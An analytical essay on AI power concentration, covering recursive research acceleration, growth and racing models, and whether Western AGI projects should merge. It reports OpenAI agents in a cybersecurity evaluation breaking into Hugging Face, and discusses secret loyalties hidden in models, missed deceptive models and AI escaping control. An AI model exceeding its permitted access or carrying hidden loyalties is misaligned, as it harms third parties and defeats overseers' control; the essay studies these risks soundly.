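A state government has also tried to check a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times).

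The suit may lead to penalties or safer practices, but it came four months after the break-in. That delay would be too long if a developer were about to gain decisive power. Still, California could sue without the agreement of the federal government or other developers, and Lin could rule against the Pentagon while it was moving to other suppliers. These checks resemble Madison's separate branches of government more than a coalition of rival companies.

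The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to help defend itself during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop many more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because attackers can change their tactics faster than hospitals and other victims can respond. The defence is only one case, but it shows a practical benefit of having models from several sources, since Hugging Face did not have to rely on the company whose agents were attacking it.

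## Whether an AI lead can grow faster than rivals can respond

The leading AI developers are only months apart, but even a small lead could become decisive if the leader used its AI to build better AI faster than its rivals could.

### The feedback loop

Researchers improve AI by thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. An AI system that does part of this work speeds up the research, which produces a better system that can do more of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" based on this loop. Its supporters expect that once AI can do most of the research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so the first developer to reach that point could never be caught.

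An ordinary lead is much less of a threat to balancing. If two factions both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio of their strengths stays the same, so the weaker one loses little by waiting. With a feedback loop, the stronger one also grows faster, so each month of waiting sets the weaker one back more than the last. Qin and Napoleon alarmed their neighbours by growing through conquest, but an AI developer can grow without taking anything from its rivals, by running more research on its own computers.

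Researchers' work is only one of the inputs to progress, so AI has to speed it up a great deal to make much difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double:

1. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. If each normally contributes half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
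2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest ideas run out first. After several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But a shortage of computing power can weaken the loop at the second step. If the computing power for experiments stayed the same, a hundredfold increase in researchers' work would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast.

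### How much time extra factions buy

Suppose *n* factions start with equal strength, and one doubles its strength relative to each of the others every *T* months. It is stronger than the rest combined after log₂(*n* − 1) doublings, or *T* × log₂(*n* − 1) months. That takes one doubling with three factions, two with five, three with nine and four with seventeen. Doubling the number of factions delays this point by about *T* months.

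The others lose some of this time noticing the threat and organising. Suppose they notice when the leader has doubled its strength, and need six more months to act. If the leader doubles every 12 months, there must be at least four factions for the others to act in time. The minimum rises to five if the leader doubles every six months, nine if every three months, and 129 if every month.

Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader, which is one form of diffusion. Suppose copying closes the gap at a rate of 10 per cent a month, with the gap measured in doublings of strength. As the gap widens, copying removes more of it each month, until it removes as much as the leader's research adds. If that research would otherwise double the leader's strength every six months, the leader stops pulling away when it is about 3.2 times as strong as each rival. It then outweighs two rivals combined but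 not four.

The table gives the number of months until the leader outweighs all the others.

| Leader's doubling time without copying | Rate of copying | 3 factions | 5 factions | 9 factions | 17 factions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 12 months | 10% a month | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 6 months | None | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 6 months | 10% a month | 9 | Never | Never | Never |
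| 3 months | None | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 months | 10% a month | 4 | 9 | 23 | Never |

If rivals don't copy the leader, the leader's doubling time matters most, and extra factions only delay domination. Copying can prevent domination, but only if it is fast compared with the leader's growth. With five factions, the copying rate has to be at least 4 per cent a month if the leader doubles every 12 months, and 17 per cent a month if it doubles every three. Extra factions also help more when copying limits the lead, because enough of them together can outweigh a leader that has reached that limit.

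The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. The model also equates AI capability with power.

A speed-up that all developers share does not widen the lead in the same way. If everyone's own research goes twice as fast, the leader's capability stays the same multiple of the others', and they reach its present level in half the time. Followers who depend on copying fare worse, because copying may still take as long as before. A leader four months ahead of them is 1.26 times as capable as they are if its capability doubles every year, but 2.5 times as capable if it doubles every three months.

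### How fast AI research is going

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic alone. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

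Anthropic's progress on an index that combines many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may therefore be pulling away, but METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one speed-up of about two times. OpenAI's came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and it put OpenAI in the lead. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and let it overtake OpenAI. Anthropic's speed-up might therefore be a delayed gain from the same training methods rather than the result of a feedback loop. METR's judgement that AI is the main cause is evidence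 against this explanation, but outsiders cannot check that judgement because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Epoch AI also found that capabilities across the industry accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. One of its measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not focused their training on the kind of task it covers.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

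gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. On that account, much of the sudden fall comes from two years of ordinary human research paying off at once. This is plausible, and it would make the sevenfold figure a poor guide to future growth.

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, so the two companies' trends can now be compared. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't measure the skills models learn in the second stage of training, such as solving science problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores depend on the training data and on how a developer splits text into units. The two curves therefore cannot show which company is ahead.

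OpenAI's reports on its own research also concern one developer. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company used AI agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The company said it had built an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the company's November figures:

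| Research task | Share that agents completed without help, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its measures of agent use suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will delay the rest. If AI makes half the work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

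The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the member of the group who expected such AI soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

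The forecast's most important evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters estimate that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. The forecast is about when the first developer will reach these milestones, not how far behind the second will be.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts overestimate how well AI handles real research. The tasks AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times as long in extrapolations from benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Agents may still speed up research by doing many short tasks, so his comparison is a better argument against full automation in 2027 than against the acceleration METR found.

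### Whether rivals would notice in time

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date.

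A leader that doubled its strength every three months would more than double it in sixteen weeks. METR also had the company's cooperation and access that a rival would not get.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable commercial concern, but it makes balancing harder, because the facts rivals could use to judge how far ahead a leader is may also help them catch up. A leader therefore has a reason to hide those facts whether or not it wants to dominate. OpenAI accepted that its loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but published them in the hope that developers would agree on common safety limits.

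### Limits on computing power

A leader that automates its researchers' work still has to run experiments, which need computing power. OpenAI says computing power is a limit that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. A rival with more chips could offset part of the leader's advantage in software. The leader could rent or buy more chips, but it would need money, suppliers and time.

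Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. If many improvements are like this, better software alone will not keep the loop going. Davidson expects the effect to be small, given how he thinks companies measure their progress. Such methods would also make copying less useful to weak rivals, since a company that stole the method in Davidson's example but could afford only the small run would gain little.

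*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Limits on computing power may therefore slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but not stop it soon.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Better AI does not immediately give its owner more factories, robots or weapons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, asks whether a country could turn a lead in AI into economic dominance without attacking anyone. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

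If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that growth could accelerate once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. In his simplest model, output after time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the speed. An economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate.

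The equation shows how a gap can widen, although it eventually makes the larger economy's output infinite, which is impossible in reality. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has three times as much halfway to the date when its output becomes infinite, and eleven times as much nine tenths of the way there. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

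Trade makes it harder for one country to dominate, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 to 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

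No country makes everything it needs, however, so a sudden end to trade would be costly. Davidson imagines that it cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of total output would keep its share, and if its economy were doubling every year or faster, it could soon recover. It might also threaten to end trade to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

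He is most uncertain about copying, which he considers the strongest objection. Rivals can copy a leader in several ways:

- They can learn from what it announces. When OpenAI presented o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar models much easier to build.
- They can build on its methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with American training techniques for its R1 model.
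- They can pay to use its AI and train their own models on the results.
- They can take apart its chips and robots.
- They can steal its secrets. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

Rivals can also hire the leader's staff. California, where most frontier developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

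A leader could close some of these routes by keeping its best models to itself. Automation might close others, because fewer people would know the secrets, leaving rivals fewer to hire or bribe. How quickly rivals have caught up with publicly sold models may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they could copy a secretive leader.

But to stop copying, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson also expects firms to make most new robots outside the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A group of allies might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, and so might a small group that had seized power in the leading country.

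The fear that some members would later outgrow the rest could keep such a bloc from forming. If 51 of 100 equal actors outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their 25 partners. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, weaker factions refuse to join a coalition for the same reason. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

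It would be much harder for one company to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level, and at that pace the company would need between eight and nine years. He later wrote that fast enough growth was more plausible if the company's AI had first rapidly improved itself.

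Physical capital grows slowly, which gives other factions more time to respond than the speed of AI research suggests. They could also see the buildup, since a company cannot easily hide trillions of dollars of factories. This protection is weaker against a leader that gains power through hacking or through weapons that need little industry. It would also end if a country used a temporary lead to claim most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a rival that later caught up on Earth would still have a tiny economy by comparison.

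### Buterin's case for mandatory diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, treats the problem as part of a longer trend in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025). Large organisations can use their size to grow faster than small ones, but he argues that two forces kept them from taking over everything long ago. Large organisations were inefficient, because they had to coordinate many people with different interests across long distances. Knowledge also spread to their rivals as people changed jobs, companies took apart one another's products and poorer countries caught up through trade.

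Buterin thinks economies of scale are now outpacing the two forces that counter them, which are the difficulty of coordinating a large organisation and the spread of know-how. Automation reduces coordination problems by letting a few people run a very large organisation. Companies can also let customers use software or a device without being able to inspect or change it, so buyers learn less about how to make it. Rapid technological progress also makes an early lead more valuable.

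His remedy is for governments to require more diffusion. He points to the European Union's rule that devices must share a standard charging port, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. He suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology openly. He also proposes letting outsiders build products that work with a dominant company's service without the company's permission.

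The growth model supports Buterin's emphasis on diffusion. With five factions and a leader that doubles every six months, raising the rate of copying from zero to 10 per cent a month prevents dominance, while adding four more factions delays it by only six months. But a tax on products would not apply to a developer that uses its best models only for its own research, which is where the feedback loop operates. Diffusion also spreads dangerous capabilities, so he wants to combine it with better defensive technology.

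Governments may not want to require diffusion either. They could gain from diffusion among their own companies, because each company would be less able to defy them, while trying to prevent diffusion to other countries. The United States already limits exports of AI chips, and Davidson thinks extending those limits is the most likely way for a group of countries to outgrow the rest.

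## One AI project or several

Mandatory diffusion would keep many AI developers in existence and bring them closer in capability. Merging the leading Western developers into one project, perhaps under the US government, would do the opposite. If that project tried to dominate, no Western rival could resist it. Supporters of a merger reply that rival developers race one another and skimp on safety, and that every extra holder of dangerous AI is another chance for misuse.

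### A race in which cutting corners helps a team win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

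Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that gives up all precautions adds 1 to its score, which equals the whole range of skill if μ is 1 but only a tenth of it if μ is 10.

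Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team values its own win *se* more than a rival's, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and at that level no team would do better by changing its choice.

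More teams raise the risk here because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make its own AI safe. The risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, *en*, so halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount. Developers who trusted one another more could therefore get the same reduction in risk without merging.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. In the table, *A* stands for *en* − *e* + 1, and Δ is the most capable team's lead over the second most capable.

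| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *c*/*A* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*A*) if μ < *A*, otherwise *A*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leading team | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ *e* |

With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these risks for two teams and for five:

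| What teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 4 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Their own capability | 67%, 83% | 8%, 33% | 1.3%, 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67%, 83% | 23%, 45% | 10%, 22% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two. When every team's capability is public, this is because the leader's average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the range of capability. The average lead falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five, so the leader has less room to be careful.

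The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. At maximum enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ, the importance of skill, passes about 7.3. At half that enmity, the threshold is about 3.8.

Balancing depends on factions knowing how strong the leader is, but in this model the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and μ at 10, making everyone's capability public raises the risk from 1.3 to 10 per cent. Publishing the size of each developer's lead could therefore expose a bid for dominance but also make developers in a close race more reckless.

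In the model, a single team would choose complete safety because it would have nobody to race. This result depends on the assumption that any team that doesn't hurry can be completely safe. The model also includes only accidents as disasters. At maximum enmity, the losing teams think the winner's success is as bad as a disaster, yet that outcome is counted as safe in the table. The model is therefore evidence about racing, but not about whether a single project would misuse its power.

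### Slowing down without merging

A more recent paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), estimates how much racing might shorten the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In its model, each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. If they race, the period lasts 18 months. If one rule sets the share for all of them at the level that is best for them jointly, it lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

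The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose to go that fast. His results therefore show how much a common rule could help if the race is that dangerous, but they are not evidence that it is.

A lab speeds up because it may win a commercial prize by finishing first, while its rivals bear part of the extra risk. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, if the total risk to the industry doesn't depend on their number. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of risk, each may race less as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

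A rule binding all the labs would remove most of the race while leaving them under separate owners. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down less than it did. On 29 September 2026, the five American frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, although the audits could make it safer.

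Rivals might sometimes hold back without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can advance at any speed or pause, while safety research progresses at a steady rate. The further AI gets ahead of safety, the higher the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, they both pause unless AI is already too far ahead of safety, in which case they race, so restraint has to begin early. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in a model of this kind, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made the race safer.

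Developers that fall behind may be a particular problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and players who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Merging the Western companies' AI projects would leave no laggards among them, but it could put Chinese developers further behind.

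### More holders, more chances of misuse

If AI can help design a deadly virus, one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ. That is 0.05 per cent for five people, 63 per cent for 10,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 100,000.

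Balancing does little to reduce this danger. The threat of a coalition can deter a faction that wants to win and survive, but not a person who wants to cause destruction. A small group can also prepare an attack without first growing strong enough for anyone to notice.

Some writers on AI safety conclude that as few people as possible should control the most powerful AI. They argue that past balances of power lasted because nobody could quickly invent new forms of power and because rulers depended on the people they ruled. If many people had AI that could design new weapons and build still better AI, any of them might suddenly overtake the rest, and each would have a reason to strike first. Preventing this would require someone to watch everybody closely, which would concentrate power in the watcher anyway. The argument applies only to AI that could threaten human survival, so someone who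 accepts it can still support wide access to today's open-weight models.

The case for a single project also depends on the few who control it treating everyone else well. Its supporters argue that rulers have been cruel mainly because they feared rivals or wanted their subjects' labour and land. A ruler with completely secure power and AI to do all the work would have neither motive, and might become kinder over time. Supporters still allow up to a 10 per cent chance of a terrible outcome.

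The record of Leopold II, king of the Belgians, is evidence against this optimism. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium but ruled the Congo as his private property, and he treated the Congolese far worse than the Belgians. Supporters can reply that he wanted the Congo's rubber, which a ruler with advanced AI would not need. But such a ruler would not need the people either, and nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes. The argument also barely covers the period before power is secure, when several people might fight for it.

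### Whether defence can keep up

In 2023 Buterin proposed a different answer to misuse, which is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" stands for acceleration. Examples are vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software mathematically proven to be secure. If attacks became difficult enough, many factions could hold powerful AI without anyone watching them all. Better defences would also help weak factions hold out against a strong one.

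These defences would have to be very good. If they stopped 99 per cent of attempts in the example above, the chance of a successful attack with 10,000 people would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. With a million people and the same defences, it would be back at 63 per cent. To keep the chance at 1 per cent, the defences would have to fail a hundredth as often.

Attackers can also choose their method. If defenders could stop 99 per cent of attacks of nine kinds but none of a tenth kind, attackers would use the tenth. AI that keeps inventing new kinds of attack would make it more likely that there is one defenders can't stop.

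Defenders far outnumber attackers, and they can use AI too, often a better model than the attacker has. For hacking, the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones gives defenders a few months to repair software. A few months may be too short for biological threats, since even the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to develop and approve. Buterin's proposal therefore supports having several developers more strongly than it supports letting everyone use those developers' most dangerous models.

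### What a merger would remove

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that this is very uncertain.

Rival developers have the expertise to spot one another's wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. A single project could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its models, which would make a coup easier. Rivals also have to sell good models to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. A single project would probably also be closer to the US government, since a president can give more attention to one project than to several.

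Rules could replace some of these checks. They could require the project to sell access to its models, publish its risk analyses and stay out of political lobbying. But the leaders of a single project could drop such a rule and lose nothing, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to rivals. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

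They also doubt that a merger would bring all the benefits its supporters expect. Western companies would stop racing one another, but China might merge its own projects and speed up. Pausing a project created to beat China would be politically hard. Competition can also improve safety, since developers examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on theft is also unclear. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them, but thieves would try harder to break in. The single project might also have as many staff and buildings as the separate projects combined.

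Hadshar and Davidson would view a merger more favourably if only a single project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation could not slow the race between companies. The case for a merger also depends on the size of the risk from AI itself. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, while Gan's main example assumes 75 per cent at full speed. Suppose a merger would halve this risk but add 10 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. It would cut the risk by 37.5 points if the risk started at 75 per cent, but by only 5 points if it started at 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should favour the merger in the first case and oppose it in the second.

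#### Struggles inside the project

Merging AI projects into one would move some of the contest for power inside it. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that a project able to take over the world would attract people who want to control it. Those who succeeded would no longer need anyone else's approval, and needing it is one of the main things that makes people behave well. Others might also stop telling them unwelcome facts. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may still be the best option.

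*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that competition for such a position favours the ruthless. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, merging two stable coalitions produces an unstable one, so former rivals inside the project might expel one another. To limit this danger, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no one person should have much control over who else holds power.

#### Single points of failure

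If several developers train their models separately, a hidden flaw in one model may be absent from the others. With one project, the same flaw could affect everyone who uses its AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would also test its models less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so it would be more likely to miss a deceptive model. It also warns that nuclear-armed rivals might attack if they thought a project was about to gain control of the world, which would be an especially dangerous form of balancing.

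#### Whether a merger is coming anyway

Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising costs point to few AI projects, but not necessarily to one. They are replying to the view that economies of scale will eventually leave only one project. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. Competition law also works against a monopoly.

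One project might still pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Rivals would then be at most a factor of ten behind on that measure, however quickly the leader improved. Enforcing this would require a government willing and able to control the leader.

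### The number of developers and the number of users

A merger would reduce the number of developers, but it need not change how many people can use the most capable AI.

| | Few people have access | Many people have access |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | A secret government project | One project that licenses its models to many companies |
| Several developers | Companies that keep their best models for themselves and approved customers | Companies that sell to the public or publish their weights |

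Racing depends mainly on the number of developers, while misuse depends mainly on how many people can use the models and what safeguards the models have. A merged project that sold its best models to everyone could therefore allow as much misuse as several companies do now. Companies could also limit misuse without merging, by restricting who may use their most dangerous models.

Restricting access also has a drawback. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers seriously but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with those companies, rather than openness regardless of the dangers.

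Hadshar and Davidson and Cotton-Barratt both discuss a design in which one project trains the most powerful models and many companies adapt them and sell access. This would stop the race to train such models while giving customers a choice of sellers. But the sellers would be independent only as long as the project kept supplying them on equal terms. When the government restricted Claude Fable, Anthropic's customers could switch to other developers, but under this design no other developer would have comparable models.

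Another option is to keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That body could slow the race without owning any models. It would still be a single point of control, but it could only refuse permission, and that power is less useful than the models themselves to someone who wants to dominate.

Gan finds that wide access could also end the race. If every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in his model the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Full publication would also give the findings to anyone who wanted to misuse them, so a policy that reduced both racing and domination could make misuse worse.

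### How many people should hold power

The number of people who decide how AI is used can differ from both the number of developers and the number of users. A single project that answered to an elected legislature could have more people in charge than five companies that each obeyed one founder.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that a nearly ideal long-term future is most likely if between 10,000 and 1 million people hold power, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. This is far more people than a small group seizing power would include, but at most about one in 8,000 of those now alive.

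The main model assumes that people divide up the resources of space after AI makes them usable. Most powerholders care only about nearby galaxies. A few, whom the article calls bodhisattvas, have the right values and want to use the distant galaxies to do as much good as possible. A few rivals want the same galaxies for something incompatible. In the model, the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of what they and these rivals hold.

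If each powerholder has a probability *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, the expected value with *N* powerholders is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ). The second factor is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. Adding powerholders therefore raises the expected value a lot at first, but hardly at all once there are many.

The article also considers destroyers, each of whom is able and willing to ruin everything. The table uses the article's example of 1 bodhisattva and 1 rival per 10,000 people, and its last column adds 1 destroyer per million.

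| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

Nobody knows the true rates, but Forethought guesses that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people are bodhisattvas, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million are destroyers. With these ranges, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000 if destroyers exist and up to a million if they don't. Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much. Better defences would make it even less likely, which would strengthen the case for having more powerholders.

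The article gives two other reasons for having many powerholders. The first is that they could jointly pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared goal a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a personal one. If everyone contributes a dollar to the shared goal, the deal breaks even with 1,000 people and benefits all of them if there are more. Such deals could need up to a million people, by the article's guess.

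The other reason is that people may reach better values by arguing with equals. Most of this benefit comes from the first 10 to 100 powerholders, because a lone ruler might hear only from flatterers. Adding more, up to about 10,000, could help if some hold rare views that contain an important insight.

The model leaves out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power illegitimately are worse than average. For these and other reasons, its author thinks the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the model's result. Powerholders may also be much more alike than they are in the model. A thousand employees who took power together through one AI company would share much of their background and outlook, so their values might be no more diverse than those of a much smaller group chosen at random.

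## States facing a leader in AI

Other countries have to decide how to respond if the United States pulls far ahead in AI, whether it ends up with one AI project or several. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often look for lessons in the early nuclear age. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

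### The American nuclear monopoly

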